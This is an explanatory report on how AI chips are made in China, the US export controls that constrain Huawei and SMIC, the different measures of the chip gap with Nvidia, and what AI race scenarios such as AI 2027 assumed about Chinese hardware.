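# Chinese AI Chipmaking and What AI Scenarios Assumed About It

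## How AI chips are made, and four ways to be behind

Chinese companies design and manufacture processors used to train and run AI models. Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics group, designs the most important of these and sells them under the name Ascend. SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of them. American export controls prevent both firms from getting much of the best foreign equipment. They compete with the American chip designer Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

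Scenarios of a US–China race to advanced AI usually assume that Chinese hardware stays years behind. Checking that assumption requires knowing how the chips are made, where export controls affect the process, and what "behind" means, since the word can refer to several different quantities.

### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip is a package that holds several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it stores and supplies the data. HBM consists of stacks of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies. Thousands of very fine wires connect each stack to the logic die through an interposer, a base layer that is usually also made of silicon.

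A single logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to a 2026 study of Huawei and Nvidia by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Designers who want more computing power in one package therefore place several logic dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large dies and surround them with eight stacks of HBM.

Memory matters as much as arithmetic because a logic die sits idle until its data arrives. How long it sits idle depends on the task. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt. This stage, called prefill, needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. The model then writes the answer piece by piece in a stage called decode, during which the chip has to read the model's weights from memory over and over. A chip with slow memory can therefore be decent at prefill but poor at decode.

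Making one chip takes several firms. Nvidia and Huawei only design chips. TSMC fabricates Nvidia's logic dies, and SMIC is Huawei's domestic fabricator. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply Nvidia's HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller Chinese firm XMC have only just begun to produce HBM in quantity. China is relatively strong in packaging, since companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done assembly work for the world's chip industry for decades. But the scarcest input limits output, so a company with logic dies for 1 million chips and HBM for 250,000 can finish only 250,000.

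### Lithography and yield

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them.

A factory without EUV can still print fine features by multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and exposes them in turn, so that the lines of one pass fall between the lines of another. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the passes before it. According to Epoch AI, pushing DUV further this way lowers throughput and raises both cost and the risk that the process fails. The lack of EUV therefore makes finer features increasingly expensive to print before it makes them impossible, if it ever does.

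Manufacturers name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres, though the names no longer correspond to a length on the chip. SMIC calls its advanced processes N+2, N+3 and so on, and outside analysts place them between the 7nm and 5nm classes. TSMC's best process fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area.

Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one, and yield falls exponentially as area grows. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of phone-sized dies (137 square millimetres) working would leave only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from two of about 665 in the previous model, the 910C. Huawei gave up computing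 area, most likely to get more working dies out of SMIC.

The simple calculation overstates the loss somewhat. Designers build spare circuits into large chips, and when a defect disables one part, the manufacturer can often switch it off and still sell the chip. The same technique later helped Nvidia get around an export rule.

### The export controls, 2019 to 2024

The US first restricted Huawei on 16 May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, added the company and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply controlled goods to organisations on this list. Huawei could still order chips from TSMC until a further rule took effect on 15 May 2020. That rule gives the US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip if Huawei designed it and the factory relies on essential equipment derived from specified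 American technology (Federal Register, 2020). Wafers already in production could ship until 14 September.

The rule had force because TSMC could not operate without such equipment. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, an analyst asked whether the company could build an advanced line without American content, and its chief executive said this would be extremely difficult. The chief financial officer added that TSMC had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it wafers after 14 September.

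Huawei still obtained chips from TSMC after the cut-off. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies inside. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that TSMC maintains it complied with the rules. Huawei's record up to 2025 therefore partly reflects Taiwanese rather than Chinese manufacturing.

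On 7 October 2022 the United States widened its controls from one company to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced restrictions on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The equipment rules, which took effect the same day, cover factories in China that make logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16nm or 14nm and below, DRAM at 18nm half-pitch or less, or NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more. If such a factory is Chinese-owned, BIS will presumptively refuse the licence. The DRAM threshold matters here because HBM is stacked DRAM. Limits on the help that US persons may give these factories took effect on 12 October, and the chip rules on 21 October.

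The chip rules covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Nvidia got around them. It used the fuses that normally disable defective circuits to slow the connections of its A100 chip, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, took some redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not announce a fix until 17 October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Chinese companies had about a year to buy near-frontier chips legally, and they bought large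 numbers of them.

BIS updated its rules again in April 2024 and on 2 December 2024. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) set out the December controls, which covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 further types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, including software that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips. It also announced 140 additions to the Entity List. Companies had until 31 December to comply with some of the controls. Chinese buyers anticipated the rule, and Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks beforehand, enough to supply Huawei's production through 2025 and into 2026. Later rules changed what Nvidia may sell to China, but they concern imports more than Chinese manufacturing.

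### Four measures of the gap

The phrase "generations behind" does not distinguish between four measures: absolute progress, lag in years, the performance ratio per chip, and total output or share of the world's computing power.

Absolute progress is how much a Chinese chip improves on its predecessors. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, which would give the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times the performance of the Ascend 950. Even at that rapid pace, a company can fall further behind competitors that improve faster.

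Lag in years is the time between the first shipment of a frontier chip with a given level of performance and the first shipment of a Chinese chip that matches it. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, and Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to it, which would make the lag about four years. The measure is coarse because chips arrive in jumps and because the answer depends on the kind of arithmetic. On 16-bit numbers, the 910C reached about 750 trillion operations a second in 2024, according to figures collected by Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia first passed that level with the H100 in 2022, so the lag on that measure was only two years. ASML's chief executive has spoken of China lagging 10 to 15 years because of the ban on EUV exports, but he was describing the technological handicap, which is consistent with a much shorter lag in finished chips.

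The performance ratio compares the best chips on sale at the same moment. It follows from the lag and from the speed of the frontier. If the frontier improves by a factor *g* each year and the follower reaches every level *L* years late, the frontier is ahead by

*ratio = g^L*

If a follower is four years behind a frontier that improves 1.5 times a year, the ratio between their chips' performance is 1.5⁴, or about 5. If the frontier improves 2 times a year, the ratio is 2⁴, or 16. The ratio roughly triples even though the lag is still four years and the follower also doubles its performance every year. To hold the ratio at 5 when the frontier speeds up from 1.5 to 2 times a year, the follower has to cut its lag from four years to about 2.3.

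Total output is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Epoch AI's estimates and projections for Huawei and Nvidia show all four measures changing at once.

| Measure | 2026 | Later | Huawei's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance of the newest Ascend | 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second | 4 times that by late 2028 | Improves |
| Lag in chip performance | 3 to 4 years | 3 to 4 years until at least 2030 | Unchanged |
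| Nvidia's lead per chip, 4-bit arithmetic | About 7 times | About 17.5 times in 2027 | Worsens |
| Nvidia's lead in yearly output, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times in 2028 | Improves |

The output gap can shrink while the chip gap grows because China starts from so little memory. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead in output into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power per gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia leads by about 73 times on the first and 2.7 times on the second, for a combined lead of almost 200 times. By 2028 the factors become 11 and 9, for a combined lead of about 100 times. These are model estimates with wide margins of error, and the 2028 figures depend on Nvidia products whose specifications are not yet final.

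In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that the per-chip gap had narrowed from about 10 times in 2018 to 3 times. They compared 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's later figures use 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips perform much faster but less precisely. Because of this difference, the two sets of figures don't show that the lead more than doubled within a year.

A country's compute share also differs from its share of chip output. It is the country's share of all computing power installed and still running, whoever made the chips and whenever they arrived. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese customers legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips that year. Huawei's share of world production is therefore a poor guide to China's share of world computing power. Older purchases soon become a small part of the total, though. If world output doubles every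 year and nothing retires, the latest year accounts for half of all the computing power ever built, so a country that stops importing chips will see its compute share fall towards its share of new production within a few years, even if its total computing power keeps growing.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic performance. Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's 8-bit throughput by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, which equal 23 million H100s.

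The unit has quirks even as a measure of arithmetic. Epoch AI rates the 910C on 16-bit arithmetic because the chip cannot process 8-bit numbers natively. On that basis the 910C counts as roughly 0.76 of an H100, while the newer 950 counts as about 0.51.

The figure does not include memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies, and both count the same. One moves 1.6 terabytes a second from memory and the other 4, which makes a large difference in decode. Huawei's projected 2028 output using Chinese HBM is about 1% of Nvidia's when measured by arithmetic and 3.2% when measured by bandwidth.

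A sum of H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. Large models run on many chips at once, and those chips spend part of their time exchanging data. Nvidia links 72 chips so that all can communicate at full speed simultaneously. Huawei's SuperPoDs join hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips on one fast network. The new one links 8,192, but distant chips have to share connections that may become congested. The sum isn't adjusted for the size of the system or for any congestion.

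Software may distort the comparison most. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is far more mature than Huawei's CANN, so an Ascend probably delivers a smaller share of its specified performance than an Nvidia chip does. The difference is hard to estimate because speed depends heavily on software. In one set of measurements that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip under one software framework and 9,228 under another.

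## What the scenarios assumed about Chinese hardware

*AI 2027* is the best-known account of a US–China race to advanced AI. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and their colleagues published it on 3 April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. By mid-2026 in the story, China is smuggling banned Taiwanese chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. Together these sources give it about 12% of the world's AI computing power, enough to keep Chinese models within months of American ones.

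The numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors. It estimates how many AI chips the world would make through the end of 2027 and who would hold them. Dean describes both estimates as fairly independent of the story about AI capabilities, so the hardware claims can turn out right even if the rest of the scenario doesn't, or vice versa.

Dean counts a chip only if its total processing performance (trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers) is at least 4,000 and that figure divided by the die area in square millimetres is at least 4. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and 19.4. Huawei's 910C also passes easily, so the thresholds don't exclude all Chinese chips. It performs roughly 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second on two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, which gives it scores of around 12,000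 and 9.

### A lag of three years

Dean expects Chinese factories to make chips "in large quantities at a quality around 3 years behind Nvidia" by 2027, with SMIC still years behind in efficiency. He doesn't derive the three-year gap from SMIC's yields or Huawei's plans, and he doesn't say whether he measures it from when a chip first ships or from when it comes into wide use.

The size of Nvidia's lead depends heavily on that choice. Dean treats the H100 as the standard chip of 2024, at 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, and the B200 as the standard chip of 2025 and 2026, at 2.5 quadrillion. He projects 6 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin chip in 2027. If the lag is counted from wide use, a Chinese chip three years behind in 2027 is about as fast as an H100, and Rubin is six times as fast. If it is counted from first shipment, the Chinese chip should match the B200, which first shipped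 in late 2024, and Rubin is only 2.4 times as fast.

On the stricter reading, Huawei looks likely to miss by about a year, since Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to the B200 until the 970 in late 2028. The looser reading is much easier to satisfy. The 910C already came fairly close to an H100, but it used logic dies made by TSMC, and the newer 950 falls further short of the H100.

Either way, Chinese chips have to improve quickly to stay three years behind, since Dean has Nvidia's standard chip improving sixfold in that time.

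### How the forecast arrives at China's share

Dean estimates shares of the world's computing power by owner and by user. His list of owners groups four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu), which together hold 9% of the total at the end of 2024 and 8% at the end of 2027.

For China's use of computing power, he takes everything those four own and adds about half of what the "rest of the world" owns. Much of that last category sits in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies probably use the chips remotely or smuggle them home. The rest of the world owned 9% in 2024, so the sum is

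*9% + ½ × 9% = 13.5%*

which he rounds to 14%. The same rule gives less for 2027, because he expects the rest of the world's holdings to shrink to 5%:

*8% + ½ × 5% = 10.5%*

Yet Dean puts China's share of use in 2027 at around 13% (about 12% in his summary). Smuggling to other Chinese organisations may account for the difference. He writes that such smuggling makes the country's total significantly higher than the four companies' holdings, but he doesn't say by how much.

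The forecast therefore combines three sources of supply: legal purchases, which become slightly harder as export controls tighten; smuggling, which continues because the United States enforces the controls poorly; and domestic production, which grows through SMIC. Dean's text doesn't divide the total among them, so the share is a weak test of Chinese chipmaking. China could hold 12% in 2027 even if SMIC did badly, because Washington might let Nvidia sell more chips to Chinese customers.

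Keeping a flat share also requires a lot of new hardware. Dean projects that the world's stock will grow from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027. If China holds 14% of the first figure and 13% of the second, its stock rises from about 1.2 million to 13 million, or elevenfold in three years.

Domestic production can't supply most of that. Dean expects the world to make 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so China would need more than 3 million that year to keep its share of new chips at 13%. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly a quarter of what China would need. Huawei isn't the only Chinese chip designer, but the forecast still depends on China getting many foreign chips.

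### "Not quickly enough to matter by 2027"

Many readers thought *AI 2027* underestimated China. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, responded in a follow-up essay, *Why America Wins*. The essay estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. It forecasts little change through 2027, even after allowing for continued smuggling and growth in Chinese manufacturing.

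The essay's 15% is slightly higher than Dean's figures. All of these are rough estimates from the same group, so a measured share of 12% or 15% would be little evidence against either source.

The essay supports its assumption that China's share stays flat with two estimates. Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and export controls make their computing power about 60% more expensive than it would otherwise be. If both are right, American companies add 4 × 1.6, or 6.4, times as much computing power as Chinese companies do, while the existing ratio is 75 to 15, or 5. If the rest of the world keeps buying a tenth of all new chips, China gets about 12% of them, so its share of the total slowly falls below 15%. "About the same" is still a fair description of that over two or three years.

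The essay is more specific about domestic chips than the forecast is. The AI Futures Project asks whether China can make its own computing power and answers, "Not quickly enough to matter by 2027." The group judged that Huawei could at the time make chips almost as good as the H100, but only with wafers from TSMC. SMIC's process had lower yields and gave worse performance. Without EUV machines, catching up fully would take many years.

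"Almost as good" overstated the 910C's performance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that the chip performs about 60% as well as an H100. This somewhat strengthens the essay's conclusion about 2027, because China was starting from further back than the AI Futures Project supposed.

The group also expects domestic production to raise China's costs at first. Even with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's frontier server for the same computing power and memory bandwidth. With wafers from SMIC and memory from CXMT, the disadvantage might grow.

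The essay's dates for Chinese catch-up depend on American policy. If enforcement of the controls stays mediocre, China may make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s. If the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components, Chinese independence could be delayed until the late 2030s. The group's summary gives 2030 as the earliest date for a fully domestic supply chain, and 2035 to 2040 if controls on the supply chain are robust.

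Making "significant amounts" of chips is very different from having a complete domestic supply chain, and Huawei may already be doing the first. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which is a lot, though few compared with Nvidia's output, and many of them use stockpiled foreign memory. Whether the forecast of the early 2030s was too late therefore depends partly on whether "homegrown" includes the memory, and on whether "significant" refers to the number of chips or to their share of the world's computing power.

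The group's argument depends on its expectation that the crucial period of AI development will fall in 2027 and 2028. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead. With weak controls, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to nearly nothing by 2030, about when it thinks Chinese chip production might start to become significant.

### Did the forecast leave out Huawei?

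On 10 April 2025, a week after *AI 2027* came out, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that the production part of the compute forecast almost completely ignored China. Another replied that the announcement had come too late to include, and that it showed Huawei could design and assemble such a system, but not that it could make the parts. The 910C's logic dies and memory all came from abroad.

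The first reader accepted the dates but still objected that Ascend chips were hardly new in 2025 and that developers had used them to train a language model by 2022. The reader said that leaving out Chinese production made the whole forecast look careless, and that friends in South Korea had reacted the same way.

A reply defending the forecast pointed out that Dean had estimated China's total computing power, including domestic chips, smuggled chips and legal purchases. CloudMatrix didn't change the result, because it was about half as cost-efficient as the systems available to American companies, which were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. The reply also gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in both computing power and AI capabilities after 2030, by which time China might have its own EUV machines and American data centres might be short of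 electricity.

The objection holds for the production part of the forecast. Dean builds world output from TSMC's packaging capacity and SK Hynix's memory production, and expects the rest of the market to follow similar trends. SMIC and CXMT start from a much smaller base and work under export controls, so they could easily grow faster or slower. The difference barely affects the world total in 2027, because Chinese output is such a small part of it, but it matters much more for forecasts that run into the 2030s.

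Another reader, commenting on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, asked for a revised forecast in which the United States loses its chip supply from Taiwan. In that forecast, the two countries would have roughly equal computing power, so China could catch up without making better chips.

### Scenarios with other premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner rated Chinese hardware more highly in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He assumed that China could already compete by building on SMIC's 7nm process and Huawei's Ascend chips. This depends more on production volume than on finer nodes, since China would need more chips to make up for their slower speed. One reader later judged online that capable Chinese chips were arriving much more slowly than Aschenbrenner had predicted, while another thought Chinese AI companies looked far more competitive than in 2024.

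*2028*, which the American AI company Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In the first, Washington tightens its controls, Chinese chipmakers remain "years behind", and American models lead by 12 to 24 months. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, even though China's chip production is still weak. Chinese developers get this close by using American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent abroad, and by training on the outputs of American models.

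Chinese hardware is therefore weak in both outcomes, and American policy determines which one occurs. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and uses the paper to argue for tighter controls, so its premises about hardware also support its policy case.

Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports the same percentages from a calculation that assumes Huawei doubles its output from 2 million chips in 2026 to 4 million in 2027.

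Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, projects that China's share of the world's AI computing capacity will rise from about 11% at the start of 2026 to around 15% by 2031. Measured in power, the world total grows from about 30 gigawatts to about 370 over that period, so China's capacity would grow roughly 17-fold, from 3.3 gigawatts to 56.

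Measuring capacity in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power because its chips do less work per watt. The same supplement puts China's current share at about 5% in H100-equivalents, which implies that Chinese capacity delivers about 40% as much computing power per watt as capacity elsewhere. If that ratio held until 2031, 15% of the gigawatts would be about 7% of the H100-equivalents.

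The 5% is also lower than Dean's forecast of a flat 12% or 13% in H100-equivalents, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Europe 2031 draws on a database of chip owners, while Dean's figure includes foreign-owned chips that Chinese companies use. His closest figure for ownership is the 8% to 9% held by the four large companies.

The rise to 15% is based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The group seems to have moved from projecting a flat share through 2027 to projecting a gradual increase by 2031, which fits its earlier view that China's position would improve in the 2030s.

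### Did any scenario assume stagnation?

None of these scenarios assumes that Chinese chipmaking will stagnate. Dean expects large quantities of domestic chips, and the AI Futures Project expects manufacturing to grow. Anthropic comes closest, writing that China has made "little progress" in many of the most complex parts of the supply chain, but it also warns that gaps in the equipment controls are speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency.

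*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* does depict literal stagnation, for the United States as much as for China. In the story, TSMC's factories are in ruins, and both countries rush to build new ones, which will take more than four years. Computing power hits a hard limit for half a decade.

Evidence that Ascend chips have improved, or that SMIC makes more of them, is therefore not enough to refute any of these scenarios. The table lists what would count against each claim.

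| Claim | Source | Period | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips are about three years behind Nvidia | Dean | 2027 | Constant lag | A lag well above or below three years |
| China uses about 12–13% of world AI computing power | Dean | To end of 2027 | Constant share | A clearly different share in H100-equivalents, including chips used abroad |
| China has about 15% of advanced AI chips | AI Futures Project | 2024–2027 | Constant share | A large rise or fall by 2027 |
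| Domestic chips come too late to matter by 2027 | AI Futures Project | 2027–2028 | Late catch-up | Chinese-made chips supplying most of China's new computing power by then |
| Significant domestic production comes in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s under strict controls | AI Futures Project | 2030s | Late catch-up | Large output with Chinese logic dies and memory before 2030 |
| SMIC's 7nm process and Ascend chips are a base for competition | Aschenbrenner | Late 2020s | Early competition | Output too small to support frontier AI development |
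| Chinese chipmakers remain years behind | Anthropic | 2028 | Continuing lag; closest to "no progress" | Competitive Chinese chips in large numbers by 2028 |
| China's share of AI capacity rises from 11% to 15% | Europe 2031 | 2026–2031 | Late catch-up | A flat or falling share in gigawatts |
| Computing power hits a hard limit after TSMC's destruction | *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | About five years | No progress, in either country | Rapid growth despite the loss of TSMC |

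## The view that the gap is holding or widening

Some analysts think the scenarios' assumptions about Chinese hardware were accurate or even too generous. They accept that Huawei's chips will improve, but they expect Nvidia's to improve at least as fast, and they doubt that China can make enough weaker chips to compensate. Chris McGuire made this case in the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis in December 2025, and Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion in 2026 using newer production estimates.

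McGuire argued that Huawei was falling further behind, and he wanted Washington to keep its export controls. The Trump administration had just announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, partly because officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire had also analysed Chinese chip production at the State Department and on the National Security Council, as he explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025. He thinks Nvidia is biased too, because if Washington permits only chips slightly better than China's best, the company gains by exaggerating how good China's best is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently called China "nanoseconds behind".

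### Comparing the best chips

McGuire took his figures from the companies themselves. Nvidia presented its roadmap in March 2025, and Huawei followed in September with plans for new Ascend chips in 2026, 2027 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. He compared each company's best current or planned chip at a given time by total processing performance, the measure Dean used. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and he expected it to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. In the interview a few months earlier, he had put the 2027 figure at 26, presumably because he paired different chips.

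Part of the increase comes from Huawei's plan for 2026. The Ascend 950 scores lower than the 910C it replaces, which McGuire took as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make what TSMC had made before. Huawei may instead have shrunk the dies to improve yields, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei used some of the 950's silicon to make the chip easier to program. But a company with plenty of good wafers would have less reason to shrink its dies, so the yield explanation partly supports McGuire.

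McGuire doesn't think Huawei is bad at designing chips. In 2019 it designed an Ascend chip that beat Nvidia's leading product on paper, and TSMC made it. Huawei then lost access to TSMC. McGuire rejects the usual argument that China will catch up in chipmaking as it did in electric cars and solar panels, because chipmaking depends on the most complicated machines anyone has built, and China can't buy them. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, added that Western companies had neglected electric cars and solar panels, whereas Nvidia and TSMC are getting enormous investment.

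Epoch AI's ratios are based on 4-bit arithmetic and rise from about 7 in 2026 to 17.5 in 2027. The 2026 ratio, 6.75 before rounding, is the 13.5 quadrillion operations a second of Nvidia's B300 divided by the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion.

Epoch still expects Huawei's lag to stay at three to four years, because Nvidia can improve its chips in all the same ways Huawei can. Those ways are denser transistors, larger dies and more dies per package. TSMC's process for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser, so Huawei has to get most of its gains from larger dies and more dies per package. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. Both companies plan to stack logic dies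 as well, Nvidia in 2028 and Huawei's Ascend line in 2030.

With a four-year lag, a ratio of 6.75 implies that Nvidia's chips improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year (1.6⁴ ≈ 6.6), and a ratio of 17.5 implies a factor of slightly more than 2. The ratio won't climb smoothly. It will jump when Rubin ships, because Rubin performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 2.6 times as many as the B300, and it will fall when Huawei's next chip appears.

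### Does the ratio still reach 17.5?

The 2027 figure therefore depends heavily on launch dates, some of which have changed. The ratio is 17.5 both for Rubin (35) against the Ascend 950 (2) and for Rubin Ultra (70, if it turns out twice as fast as Rubin) against the Ascend 960 as Huawei first planned it (4).

Neither pairing now fits most of 2027. Epoch AI cites reports that the Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028, and its central estimate is that the chip will be only slightly faster than Rubin. In September 2026, Huawei announced an earlier release for the 960. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, one version should arrive in the first quarter of 2027. A second, due in the third quarter, has twice the 4-bit speed that Huawei had announced a year earlier.

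The first version performs 4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, so Rubin is about 9 times as fast. The second performs 8 quadrillion when running finished models. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 quadrillion for that task, which is about 6 times as fast. If both companies keep to their plans, Nvidia's lead per chip in late 2027 will be close to its lead over the 950 in 2026. The claim that the gap will more than double by then no longer holds for 4-bit arithmetic.

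Huawei's revision does less for training. Both versions of the 960 reach 2 quadrillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which Huawei lists for that purpose. That is about as fast as the H100, which began shipping in 2022, so the lag in 8-bit arithmetic is more than four years. In 4-bit arithmetic, the second 960 is as fast as Huawei had originally planned to make the 970, which Epoch expected to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The lag there may be under three years.

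Somala and Bye (2026) summarised Epoch's study in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a week after Huawei announced the new dates. Even after accounting for the accelerated roadmap, they expected Huawei to remain around four years behind through 2030 in both chip performance and total production. The current roadmaps fit a steady lag better than a growing one.

Other estimates of the ratio are somewhat lower than Epoch's 6.75. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s match one Blackwell chip, and reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors a figure of four. Some of the difference may come from the number format, since Nvidia's newest chips gain most at 4 bits. Liang's estimate deserves some weight because DeepSeek has tried to train models on Ascend chips, but even four to one is a large disadvantage.

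### Multiplying by the number of chips

Huawei has said that it can make up for weaker chips by making more of them. McGuire tested that claim with two production scenarios. The median scenario uses the highest public estimates for 2025 and assumes output grows from there. The other doubles every figure in the median scenario. He also generously assumes that Huawei can link any number of chips without losing performance.

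| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, yet its share falls by more than half. McGuire assumes that Huawei switches from the 910C to the 950, which has about two thirds of the arithmetic performance, so its total computing power grows about 3.3 times. Nvidia more than doubles its number of chips over the same period and makes each one several times as powerful.

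If 4 million chips give 2%, as in the last column, matching Nvidia would take about 200 million. McGuire reached the same number in the ChinaTalk interview by a slightly different route. He calculated that, even with yields he considered generous, Huawei would need 11 million wafers a year, when TSMC made about 17 million for all its customers.

Epoch AI estimates 2026 production in more detail. It calculates how many chips of each type Huawei can supply with memory, then converts those numbers into H100-equivalents. The figures below are rounded.

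| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| All Ascend chips | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 870,000 |

The total is close to Epoch's own median of 880,000, which is 3.8% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. The 25-fold difference that Epoch reports arises because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and its average chip is six to seven times as powerful.

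Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Epoch puts Huawei at no more than 6% of Nvidia's output. The least certain input is the quantity of smuggled memory, which Epoch infers from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative. About 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on that memory. Without them, Huawei's share would be a little over 3%, so a large error in the memory estimate would barely change the conclusion. To reach 10% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would have to make nearly 4 million chips of the same average quality in 2026.

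### How the 2025 forecast has held up

For 2026, McGuire gave a range of 1 million to 2 million Huawei chips, and Epoch's estimate is in the middle of that range. Figures from the market research firm IDC are consistent with it. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of the year. Huawei would pass McGuire's median case even if shipments fell in the second half. To reach 1.5 million, the midpoint of the range, it would have to ship another 928,000, which is plausible because the 950DT isn't due until the fourth quarter. It would have to ship 1.43 million to reach 2 million, two and a half times as many as in the first half.

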